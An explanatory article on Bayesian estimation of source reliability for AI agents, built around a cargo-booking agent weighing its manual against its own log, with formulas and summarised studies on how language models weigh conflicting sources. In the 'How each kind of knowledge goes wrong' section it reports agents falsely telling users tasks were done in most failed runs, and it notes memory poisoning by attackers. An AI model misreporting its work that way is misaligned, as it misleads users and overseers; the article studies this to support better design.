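# Bayesian estimation of source reliability in AI agents, and how to resolve conflicts between static knowledge and experience

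## Static knowledge, experience and conflicting reports

Bayesian estimation of source reliability is a way of deciding how much to believe a source that is sometimes wrong. It uses a probability that the source's next claim will be true, which rises when checks confirm the source's claims and falls when they don't. Philosophers and psychologists worked out much of the mathematics for human testimony. A newer use is in AI agents, which often have both information people gave them before deployment and information they have learned by acting, and the two can conflict.

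An agent that books cargo for a shipping company may face conflicting guidance when a vessel's usual port closes. The company's operations manual, which the agent received before it began work, may direct the cargo to port A, while the agent's own log of earlier bookings points to port B. *PRECEPT* (Shahmansoori, 2026), which presents a framework for agents that learn while in use, includes a simulated test of this kind, with four port-closure conditions, four alternative ports and, in some runs, deliberately false documents.

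The manual and the log are both sources because each supplies claims and the agent can track each under one identity. The manual is static knowledge, which the agent's actions do not change. The log is experience-based knowledge, which the agent recorded or inferred from the results of its actions. A source's reliability is the probability that its claim of a given kind is true, so a manual may be highly reliable on customs forms but unreliable on rerouting.

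### How an agent stores what it knows

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. An agent runs such a model in a loop, which *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. The agent observes its environment, may retrieve something from memory, chooses an action such as a message or a booking request, receives feedback, and may write to memory. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, cannot change quickly, so the agent usually carries what it learns from one task to the next through an external store.

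The manual and the log can reach the model by the same route: software cuts the text into passages, searches for those that resemble the task, and places them in the model's input. The two differ in origin. Classical retrieval draws on documents that somebody else maintains, while agent memory comes from the agent's own actions and their results, though Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary has blurred. Shahmansoori separates four stores: documents loaded before deployment, information gathered from the web and other services at runtime, records of past tasks, and rules learned from successful solutions. The runtime store is called "dynamic experience", but a web page is not a result of the agent's own actions, so an agent tracking reliability would do better to treat each website as a separate source.

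A log also mixes records of outcomes, such as "The vessel cleared port B in two days on 3 March", with rules that the agent inferred from outcomes, such as "Use port B when the usual port closes". The agent can infer a bad rule from accurate records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue for keeping the records and rebuilding the rules on demand, because a wrong rule shapes later actions, and the new rules that the agent derives from those actions repeat the mistake.

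### How each kind of knowledge goes wrong

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested coding agents whose project instructions contained an outdated line. The agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and followed an outdated procedure in 55 of 80. An outdated file location misled them in none of 84 runs, because they found the right file within two calls without needing the instruction. The outdated test command did little damage, since the agents still fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs, but outdated information that sent a vessel to a closed port would do more.

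A manual can also be wrong or incomplete from the start. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the reference documentation of Todoist, a task-list product, with two connectors built for it, and found that priority 1 is the highest in some places and priority 4 in others. Someone may also have planted the manual or a page of it. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, lists contamination of the knowledge base by untrusted sources as one of the weaknesses of agents.

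First-hand experience should often override static knowledge, but it can mislead, first because there may be very little of it. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 language models a choice between two tools, one with a recorded success rate of 80 to 93 per cent and the other of 50 to 70 per cent. In a scripted earlier run, the better tool had failed by chance, and the model had written a lesson from that failure. With the lesson in memory, the models picked the worse tool in 11.6 per cent of next runs, compared with 0.4 per cent with an irrelevant note, although they could see the full log of hundreds of runs in both cases. Most of the effect arose where the log did not state that failures were independent, so a recent failure might reasonably suggest a fault. For five of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the effect was small or absent.

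Agents can also misread their own experience. Some agents write a short diagnosis after each failure and read it before the next attempt. *Honest Lying* (2026) examines agents that store a false diagnosis, retrieve it and keep acting on it. For example, an agent that wrongly concludes that port B always refuses refrigerated cargo will never send any there again, so it never sees a result that could correct the error. Other errors spread when an agent imitates flawed examples in its memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) added noise to the initial memory of a driving agent, and its performance fell rapidly within 500 executions.

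A lesson may also be correct but apply to a different task. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) distinguishes these cases from false memories when it classifies the causes of failure, and a reliability estimate should do the same. If port B suits containers but the agent sends grain there, the failure should not lower the log's estimated reliability on containers.

Experience can mislead an agent after its environment changes. Xu and colleagues had agents complete a task with a calendar, a task list or a mail client, changed one detail of the interface without telling them, and then set a second task of the same kind. When the documentation did not explain what a value meant, agents with valid experience succeeded every time, agents with no experience succeeded in 63 per cent of tasks, and agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 23 per cent. Agents in this last group told the user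 that the task was done in 92 per cent of their failed runs. An agent that fills its log from its own reports would record those failures as successes, so the log would appear more reliable while its real reliability fell. An attacker can produce the same result by poisoning the memory.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

This case involves three separate questions: whether port A will accept the cargo, which is about the world; how often the manual is right about rerouting, which is about a source; and where to send the vessel, which is a decision. The decision depends on how serious a mistake would be as well as on what is probable.

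Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, distinguish credence in a hypothesis from the estimated reliability of the source reporting it. A source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true, since a good manual contains some errors and a poor one is sometimes right. Research on credibility similarly distinguishes a message from its source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, made conflicting messages equally plausible so that any preference a model showed would be due to the named source.

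An agent may also misread a correct source. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) measured the effect of misreading sources separately from the effect of weighing them badly. It used simulated profiles, plans, self-reports and logs, each with its own typical errors. For example, profiles go out of date, plans are optimistic and logs have gaps. A program that had learned these errors answered 82.3 per cent of questions correctly from the exact contents of the sources, and 80.3 per cent from what a language model had extracted from them. When the language model GPT-5.4 replaced the program and used the same extracted contents, accuracy fell to 71.4 per cent, so weighing the sources was the harder part in that test.

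### From a report to a belief

Bayes' rule determines how much a report should change the probability of a claim. It combines the prior, which is the probability of the claim before the report, with two likelihoods, which are the probabilities of getting that report if the claim is true and if it is false. The result is the posterior, the probability of the claim after the report.

Suppose that exactly one of the two ports will accept the cargo, and that the agent starts with no preference, so the prior for port A is 0.5. In earlier checks, the manual was right about rerouting seven times and wrong once. The agent adds one to each count, so that a short record never yields certainty, and estimates the manual's reliability as 8/10, or 0.8. This estimate is the mean of a Beta distribution, which uses two counts to describe uncertainty about a probability. The log was right in both of its checks,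 so the same calculation gives 3/4, or 0.75.

If port A is the right one, the manual lists it with probability 0.8. If port B is right, the manual lists port A with probability 0.2. Write r for the reliability of a source that names port A:

P(A after the report) = r × P(A) / [r × P(A) + (1 − r) × (1 − P(A))]

With the manual's figures, this is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. That posterior becomes the prior for the log's report, which favours port B. The log would favour port B with probability 0.25 if port A were right and 0.75 if port B were right, so the belief in port A falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.15), or about 0.57. A log with a reliability of 0.5 would have left the belief at 0.8, because a source that is right half the time between two options provides no information.

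The calculation assumes that the manual and the log err independently. If the log entry were just the agent's summary of the manual, it would add no evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this point by showing that the correct belief depends on the set of distinct observations behind the reports, so a relayed copy leaves it unchanged. An agent can apply this only if it records each claim's provenance, meaning where the claim came from and which channels it passed through.

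With a 0.57 probability that port A will accept, the agent should choose port A if both mistakes are equally bad. But suppose a wasted call at port A loses five days and one at port B loses one day. The expected delay is then about 2.1 days for port A and 0.6 for port B, so the agent should sail for port B even though it still believes port A is more likely to accept. If the ports take bookings in advance, asking port A before sailing is better than either choice.

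### From a check to an estimate of the source

The agent sends a booking request to port A, which refuses it because the terminal has closed. The manual's claim was therefore false, and since one of the two ports had to be right, the log's claim was true.

| Source | Checks before | Reliability before | Checks after | Reliability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (port A) | 7 right, 1 wrong | 0.80 | 7 right, 2 wrong | 0.73 |
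| Log (port B) | 2 right, 0 wrong | 0.75 | 3 right, 0 wrong | 0.80 |

The agent now trusts the log more than the manual. If the two disagree again at the next closure and the agent again starts from 0.5, its belief in the manual's port will be 0.40 instead of 0.57. With four possible ports, the agent would learn less from a refusal at port A, which would count against the manual but would not show that port B was right.

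All this depends on checking outcomes, and the check can mislead. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) point out that learning from outcomes treats them as certain, although strictly speaking they never are. For example, a booking request that fails because the connection timed out gives no evidence about whether the terminal is open. Shahmansoori therefore sorts errors into closures and other impossibilities, temporary conditions such as congestion, and passing faults such as timeouts.

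Beliefs about a claim and its source can influence each other even when nobody checks the claim. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) showed people statements such as a nurse's claim that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. How reliable the source seemed affected how much people believed a claim, and an unexpected claim made the source seem less reliable. In the same way, an agent would trust a manual less if it listed a landlocked town as a port, even before any ship tried to sail there. The risk is that the agent loses trust in a source for contradicting a belief that was itself wrong.

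### What the model already knows

The knowledge a language model stores in its parameters during training is another static source, and like any manual it can be out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning (2026)* tested twelve models on facts that had been reversed. The models did well on long-settled reversals and worse on recent ones, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.87 and a small Qwen model scored 0.61.

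Trained-in knowledge can also override better information. In one of Shahmansoori's tests, the correct service was "salesforce-backup", but an agent running on the older, small model GPT-4o-mini chose the famous name "salesforce" on all five attempts, despite guidance in its input. The opposite error occurs in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, where a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right unaided.

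An agent can judge the reliability of trained-in knowledge mainly by its track record because, unlike a manual, it has no date or page to look up. To build that record, the agent can ask the model the question without any documents, store the answer as a separate report, and score it when the outcome is known. This only partly isolates trained-in knowledge as a source, because the same model also reads the manual and interprets the log.

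### The procedure in order

1. Store each claim with its source, date, provenance and kind, and count copies of one report once.
2. Give each source a starting reliability for that kind of claim.
3. Compare the claims that bear on the task, and look for any that cannot both be true.
4. Combine the conflicting reports by Bayes' rule into a probability for each claim.
5. Weigh those probabilities against the cost of each mistake, then act, check first, or refer the matter to a person.
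6. Observe the result, and decide whether it is a verified outcome, meaning one that shows whether a claim was true.
7. Reduce the weight of old evidence, so that a source can lose or regain its standing as conditions change.
8. Update the reliability of each source whose claim the outcome tested, and of no other. Choosing port A is not evidence that port A was right, and an agent that counts it as evidence will grow more confident in whichever source it already prefers.

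## What language models do when sources conflict, and when a reliability estimate helps

To maintain a reliability estimate, the agent has to record each claim and its source, check outcomes and update the counts. A developer could instead give the language model both the manual and the log and let it choose, or write a fixed rule such as "the newest entry wins". Whether an estimate is worth building depends on how well these simpler options work.

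### Which sources models favour

Schuster and colleagues tested how 13 open-weight models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, choose between named sources. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities. The tables in each pair disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each answer with no source named, then attached a source to each table and measured how far the probability moved. The sources were fictional too, so the model could not rely on what it had learned about real ones. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because models tend to favour an answer based on its position.

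All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. No source in the test had a track record, so the ranking works like a prior. It may be a reasonable starting guess, but an agent can't learn from it how often its own manual is right about ports.

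Repetition reversed this ranking. When a government table appeared once and a conflicting table from one social media user appeared twice, all the models favoured the user's table, and the average shift in preference was 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when the two copies were credited to different users, but only 6 points when a single copy carried both users' names, and in that case the models still favoured the government. The models responded mainly to repeated text and very little to the number of people behind it, when the number of people should have mattered more. An agent's log can trigger the same error, because several summaries in it may describe the same booking at port B.

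Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training one small model further and adding a prompt about credibility cut the effect by up to 79 per cent and kept at least 72.5 per cent of the original preference. Removing duplicates before the model reads them is simpler, though Schuster and colleagues note that this is harder with real documents than with identical tables. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without reasoning first, so the effects may differ in current agents.

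### Recognising the better source and using it

A model can identify the better source and still not follow it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measured the two abilities separately in 13 models. In one test, two sources made conflicting reports. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which report the model supported. They then swapped the records and left everything else the same. A model that always follows the better record would change its choice every time and score 100, while a model that ignores the records would score 0.

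| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

Zhang and colleagues did not set a correct answer for this test, but Bayes' rule gives one if the two reports start out equally probable. The source with the weaker record did no better than chance, so the agent should follow the other one every time. GPT-6 Sol did so. GPT-5.4 almost never changed its choice, although it always identified the better record. Keeping an accurate tally and showing it to the model might be enough with GPT-6 Sol, but a developer using GPT-5.4 would need to do more.

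The researchers tried to correct this in three Qwen models. Restating the facts about the sources just before the decision raised the score from 1 to 26 points in one model with 27 billion parameters, and from 5 to 14 in another. When they organised those facts into a record and added a rule for weighing evidence, both models reached about 65 points. The smallest model, with 9 billion parameters, stayed below 1 point whatever they tried.

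Giving the model a reliability figure doesn't always work either. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a sentence saying that a source of a given reliability had chosen a particular wrong option. They counted how often each model switched to that option on questions it had answered correctly without the sentence.

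| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Switching can be reasonable when a source is right 90 per cent of the time, but Qwen3-32B followed the source about equally often at all three reliability levels, so it was not using the number. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, and models that reason first may do better. However, an agent's software could correctly calculate a reliability of 0.8 for the manual and write it into the model's input without affecting the model's choice. It is safer for the software to also combine the reports and give the model the resulting probabilities for port A and port B.

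Models have more trouble when given only a source's name. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a real news site had given a different figure. If the models had weighed sites by reliability, they would have revised their answers more for the more reliable sites. The size of the revision had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability, and 0.07 with its popularity.

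The models judged the sites' reliability moderately well but only partly applied those judgements in their revisions. When the researchers asked them to rate each site first, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with published reliability scores, and their revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings. Rating the site first helped, but the correlation between revisions and actual reliability still reached only 0.09. Larger and newer models were no better, though the newest model tested was GPT-5.

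Models can also mistake the appearance of rigour for reliability. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), six models read a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source described its method and added statistics. In some versions these statistics were impossible, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the number of customers surveyed. The models nearly always caught this error when they reviewed the claim alone. In the discussion, however, adding impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74 per cent as much as adding valid ones, across the three subjects tested. Instructions to check the figures made some models more sceptical of both valid and impossible statistics.

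### A curated table against a corrupted memory

*Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar conflict in a working agent. The agent ran on GPT 5.6 terra and searched synthetic recordings of a car's interior for faults such as dropouts and clipping. Its detection programs needed thresholds for when a signal counts as faulty. A table in a curated file held the correct thresholds, and the researchers put a corrupted copy of this table in the agent's memory file.

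| Instructions | Used the curated table only | Used the corrupted table only | Used both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned both sources equally | 25 of 30 runs | 4 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Favoured the curated file | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Mentioned both equally, with more reasoning | 17 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

More reasoning made the agent consult both tables more often but did not reliably improve its answers. When the instructions favoured the curated file, the average score rose to at least 0.99 out of 1 on all three tasks, compared with 0.90 to 0.98 under even-handed instructions.

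A sentence in the instructions may not be able to replace a reliability estimate, because the researchers knew which table was correct and a developer often doesn't. They did not test instructions that favoured the memory, or a case in which the curated file was out of date and the memory was right. With an outdated file, the same instruction would probably have led the agent to the wrong table almost every time. *MemToC* (2026), which tests conflicts between a model's trained-in knowledge and the output of its tools, makes the related point that counting which source a model follows doesn't show whether its deference was useful or harmful.

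The agent also could not learn which table worked better, because every run started afresh and the corrupted table was planted by the researchers rather than built from experience. Hildenbrand and colleagues could not explain why the agent usually preferred the curated file when its instructions were neutral. An agent that kept its results between runs could try both tables on recordings with known faults and count how many it found with each.

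### When Bayesian updating made no difference

Another option that takes little computation is to keep the newest value and discard the old one. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) compares this rule with Bayesian updating in Nous, a memory system for agents. For each attribute of a person or thing, such as someone's employer, Nous stores a probability for every value it has encountered and updates those probabilities when it receives a new report.

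The first comparison used LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations spread over many sessions. On 385 questions from three of its conversations, the full system scored 69.62 when a language model judged the answers. Replacing Bayesian updating with "keep the newest value" raised the score to 72.46. On a stricter measure, based on the words an answer shares with the correct one, the full system scored 36.77 and the simpler version 36.27. Gaps this small could be due to chance, so the test provides no evidence that Bayesian updating helped.

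Singh's explanation is that LoCoMo rarely contains the kind of conflict that Bayesian updating is meant to resolve. Most of its facts either appear once or change, as when someone moves to a new job, in which case the newest value is right. Nous also treated every report as equally reliable, so it could not favor more reliable sources.

### Why a constant reliability follows the newest report

Suppose only two ports are possible and the agent gives every report a reliability of 0.8. Each report then multiplies the odds on the port it names by 0.8/0.2, or 4. One report for port A and one for port B cancel out, even if the first comes from a source that is nearly always right and the second from one that is often wrong. Every report therefore counts as one equal vote for the port it names.

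Nous favours recent reports, whereas a pure vote count would ignore their order. This is because Nous gives a new value a small fixed starting probability, however many reports support the old one. Suppose ten reports have named port A, and then a report names port B for the first time. If port B starts at 0.01 and the system treats every report as 99 per cent reliable, the probability of port B rises to about 0.5 after that report and about 0.99 after a second. The two new reports outweigh the ten old ones, even though there is no evidence that their source is any better.

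Singh used a simulation without a language model to test the effect of giving every report the same reliability. Bayesian updating scored 67.1 under this condition, below the newest-value rule's 73.5. When each report carried the true reliability of its source, Bayesian updating scored 100, compared with 74.3 for the newest-value rule and 48.2 for choosing the most frequent value.

### When reports carry a signal of reliability

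In practice, an agent isn't given the true reliability of each source, so Singh had a language model estimate the reliability of each statement from its wording. Phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" lowered the estimate, while "confirmed" and "definitely" raised it. The test used 60 synthetic scenarios in which a series of statements, some false, described an attribute that might change. Singh compared Nous with the newest-value rule, the most frequent value, and a language model that read every statement in order.

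| Situation | Nous with reliability estimates | Newest value | Most frequent value | Model reading every statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value stays the same, but some reports are false | 100 | 42 | 100 | 75 |
| Reports of different reliability conflict | 100 | 25 | 0 | 83 |
| The value changes, with clear reports | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| The value has changed recently | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
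| Average of the four situations above | 100 | 67 | 46 | 90 |
| Confident wording goes with false statements | 0 | 42 | 50 | 17 |

The advantage over the newest-value rule came entirely from the first two situations, in which a false report could arrive after a true one. When the value had changed, the newest-value rule was also perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading every statement, came much closer than the newest-value rule. It dates from 2025, so a current model might close more of the gap.

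The perfect average does not predict how well Nous would do in use, because Singh wrote the first four kinds of scenario so that confident statements tended to be true. These scenarios show that Bayesian updating works well when wording is a good signal of reliability, but they don't show that it is one in real conversations. In the last kind of scenario, the wording was misleading and Nous failed every time, which was worse than ignoring reliability. An attacker can deliberately create that situation by writing falsehoods confidently, as Singh's separate poisoning experiments confirm.

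The shipping agent could learn little from a source's wording, because a manual lists open and closed terminals in the same confident tone and log entries rarely contain phrases like "I think". The agent would learn more by checking whether the ports each source suggested accepted the cargo.

### Conditions for a benefit

An explicit estimate is useful only if the sources conflict. If the manual and the log nearly always agree, the agent will rarely need to choose between them. If they disagree only because ports have changed, and the newer entry is nearly always right, the newest-value rule will do just as well with less work. A developer can check this before building anything by counting how often the sources disagreed in past tasks and how often the newer claim was wrong.

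The sources must also differ in reliability. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which a model first sees only how four other models answered earlier questions, and summarises which were reliable. It then receives that summary with a new question and the other models' answers to it. Keeping the new question out of the first step prevents a plausible answer from influencing the judgement of its source.

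The researchers compared this method with giving the model the other models' answers but no history. In one test on 90 exam questions, three of the four other models gave deliberately wrong answers and the fourth was always right. The method let Gemini 3 Flash answer 12 more questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answer three more. With ordinary models that were all trying to be correct, the gains were three questions for Gemini 3 Flash and one for GPT-5.2. Identifying a reliable source helps only if that source has information the agent lacks, and the researchers suggest that Gemini models gained little in the second test because the strongest of the four was Gemini 3 Flash itself.

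Finally, the agent needs a signal that tracks the difference in reliability. A model's own impression of a document may not be enough. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. The documents may have differed little in quality, or the model may have missed the differences. Verified outcomes are a better signal because they depend on what happened rather than how a source looks.

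The shipping agent meets these conditions for port closures. Its manual and log disagree, each is sometimes wrong, and a terminal's reply to a booking request usually shows which is right. It may not meet them for customs forms. If the log has never contradicted the manual on those, the agent can follow the manual. Even for closures, the estimate will improve slowly if a port closes only once or twice a year. Until the agent has more checks, its choices will depend largely on the reliability it first assigned to each source.

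## Choosing a model of a source's reliability

A model of reliability determines what the agent stores about a source and how far each check moves the estimate. The manual's estimate of 0.8 came from the simplest model, which stores two counts. A developer needs a model that stores more when a source's errors follow a pattern that two counts can't capture.

### The Beta-Bernoulli model

The Beta-Bernoulli model assumes that a source is right with a fixed but unknown probability. The distribution Beta(α, β) describes what the agent believes about that probability. Each checked claim adds 1 to α if it was right or 1 to β if it was wrong.

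mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / [(α + β)² × (α + β + 1)]

The mean is the probability that the source's next claim will be true. The variance measures how unsure the agent is about the source's reliability. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is on the same scale as the reliability. The manual's estimate of 0.80 is the mean of Beta(8, 2), which has a standard deviation of 0.12. The log's estimate of 0.75 is the mean of Beta(3, 1), which has a standard deviation of 0.19. The means are close, but the agent is less sure of the log's reliability.

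Two sources can have the same mean and respond very differently to new evidence:

| Starting distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean after three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

Before the failures, a single report from either source would have the same effect on the agent's beliefs, because Bayes' rule uses only the mean. But one more check would move the Beta(2, 2) estimate to 0.4 or 0.6 and would barely move the other, so an agent that can make only one check should usually check the source it knows less about.

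Ordinary software should do this arithmetic, since it only has to add 1 to a count. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared language models' own probability updates with exact Bayesian ones in two test environments. Without reasoning, the models drifted far from the correct values after a few observations, and relying on their updates cut final success rates by at least 30 per cent. Reasoning narrowed the gap, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten observations, but the models typically generated thousands of unnecessary tokens (fragments of words) rechecking answers that were already correct.

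### How strong the prior should be

The starting counts set both the initial estimate of a source's reliability and how much evidence it would take to change that estimate. Shahmansoori starts static knowledge at Beta(5, 5), with a mean of 0.50, and dynamic experience at Beta(5, 3), with a mean of 0.625. The reasoning is that static knowledge is unverified and should be trusted only after checks support it, while first-hand results deserve moderate confidence from the start. These counts have the same effect as ten earlier checks of the manual and eight of the log. Statisticians call such imaginary checks pseudo-observations.

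Shahmansoori mistakenly describes Beta(5, 5) as "maximum uncertainty". Its mean is neutral between right and wrong, but it gives a 90 per cent probability that the manual's reliability lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The flat prior Beta(1, 1), under which every reliability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, gives that range only 50 per cent. An agent that starts from Beta(5, 5) is therefore already fairly confident that the manual is mediocre.

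| Starting distribution | Successes in a row to reach 0.8 | Failures in a row to fall to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Beta(5, 5), static knowledge | 15 | 15 |
| Beta(5, 3), experience | 7 | 17 |

Reversing the order of the two sources takes fewer checks. If nobody checks the log, the manual overtakes it after four successes in a row, which raise the manual's mean to 0.64. If nobody checks the manual, the log falls below the manual after three failures in a row. When only two ports are possible, a check that confirms one source refutes the other, so two checks that confirm the manual are enough to put it ahead. Shahmansoori's default rule also multiplies each source's reliability by a confidence in the retrieved item, which starts at 0.9 for static knowledge and 0.8 for experience. With those values, the log leads by only 0.50 to 0.45, and two successes put the manual ahead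 even if nobody checks the log.

The strength of the prior matters most when checks are rare. If a port closes once or twice a year, it could take two to four years to see the manual succeed four times in a row. Shahmansoori's runs with false documents each produced at least 73 conflicts, enough to overwhelm either prior.

*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) uses a much weaker prior to estimate how often one agent can successfully start work before another has finished. The prior's two starting counts always add to 2, and only the mean varies with the type of task. A starting mean of 0.7 gives Beta(1.4, 0.6), whose mean rises to 0.80 after one success and 0.85 after a second, then falls to 0.68 after a failure. With a prior worth ten observations, Beta(7, 3), the same three results would give 0.73, 0.75 and 0.69.

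A developer can therefore choose the mean and the strength separately. After n checks, a prior worth k observations has a weight of k / (k + n) in the estimate. After ten checks, that weight is one half for a prior worth ten observations and one sixth for a prior worth two. A strong prior makes sense if the developer has records of how similar manuals performed. If the starting mean is only a guess, a prior worth about two observations is safer.

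The mean also needs thought, because 0.5 is neutral only when there are two options. With two options, an agent using Bayes' rule would ignore a manual that starts at Beta(5, 5). With four equally likely ports, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so the same manual would raise the probability of the port it names from 0.25 to 0.5.

### Separate rates for false claims and omissions

A single reliability treats all errors alike, but a list of ports that accept refrigerated cargo can be wrong in two ways: it can include a port that refuses the cargo or leave out one that accepts it. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, describe a model with a separate rate for each. Let p be the probability that the source lists a port that accepts, and q the probability that it lists a port that refuses. Suppose that half of all ports accept refrigerated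 cargo:

| Source | p | q | Overall accuracy | Probability of acceptance if listed | Probability of acceptance if not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Log | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

The two sources are equally accurate overall, but the agent should trust the manual more when it includes a port and the log more when it leaves one out. When several independent sources have the same rates, and n of them list a port while m do not, the probability that the port accepts is:

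P(accepts) = h / [h + (1 − h) × (q/p)ⁿ × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))ᵐ]

Here h is the prior probability that the port accepts. If two sources had the manual's rates, and one listed a port that the other left out, the probability that it accepts would be 0.92. If both sources instead had a single reliability of 0.79, their reports would cancel out and leave the probability at 0.5.

To learn the rates, the agent keeps a Beta distribution for each. It updates the one for p only with ports that turn out to accept connections, and the one for q only with ports that refuse them. It also has to check some ports that the source didn't list.

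Several simpler models are special cases of this one. The Beta-Bernoulli model is the case where q equals 1 − p, so the source is equally accurate whether or not the port accepts. Haenni and Hartmann's "yes-man" gives a positive report whatever the truth, so its reports carry no information even if most of them are correct. Other sources are conclusive for only one answer. For example, if a port's status page always shows "open" when the terminal is open, but sometimes also when it is closed, only a report of "closed" is certain to be correct.

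### A source that is either reliable or random

Some sources fail completely. A tool that normally reads a port's live database may lose its connection and start returning made-up answers. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann proposed a model that suits this case, in which a source is either perfectly reliable or random. A random source makes a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth. Let R be the probability that the source is reliable and h the probability of the claim. After a positive report, as Merdes and colleagues explain, both change:

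new h = h × [R + (1 − R) × a] / {h × [R + (1 − R) × a] + (1 − h) × (1 − R) × a}

new R = h × R / [h × R + (1 − R) × a]

Suppose R is 0.6, a is 0.5 and the agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to port A being open. If the tool then reports that the port is open, that probability rises to 0.5, and the probability that the tool is working falls from 0.6 to 0.375.

This model differs most from the Beta-Bernoulli model when someone checks the source's claims. Seven correct claims would raise R from 0.5 to 0.99, but a single verified error would reduce it to zero, because the model assumes that a reliable source never makes a mistake. That is reasonable for a tool that either has a connection or doesn't. It would be a poor assumption for the manual, because one error in eight claims would make the manual worthless as evidence.

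In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau criticises the assumption that unreliable sources report at random. An outdated manual, for example, is unreliable but names the same closed port every time. Merdes and colleagues defend the assumption as a minimal model for an agent that knows little about how the source produces its reports.

Haenni and Hartmann also offer a method, based on Dempster-Shafer theory, that leaves the behaviour of a faulty source unspecified. Suppose the manual works properly with probability 0.8 and the log with probability 0.75. The manual names port A, the log names a different port, and the agent doesn't know how either source behaves when it fails. The method gives port A a degree of support of 0.50 and a degree of possibility of 0.625. The gap between the two figures measures how much the agent doesn't know, so an agent that can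 ask a person could do so when the gap is large.

### A source that is systematically wrong

A source can also be wrong more often than chance. Merdes and colleagues give the example of a measuring instrument with the ends of its scale mixed up, so it shows "hot" when it is cold. A manual that swapped the codes of two ports would be wrong in the same way. The model in Olsson's *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2011) allows for this by spreading the agent's belief over every reliability from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right).

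With two options, a source that is right 10 per cent of the time is as useful as one that is right 90 per cent of the time, because the agent can choose the other option. With four equally likely ports, the 10 per cent source is much less useful, because its report lowers the probability of the named port to 0.1 but raises each of the others only to 0.3, assuming that its errors are spread evenly.

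The agent can update this model before anyone checks the claim. If P is the agent's belief in the claim before the report, each possible reliability x changes in weight as follows:

new weight of x ∝ old weight of x × [x × P + (1 − x) × (1 − P)]

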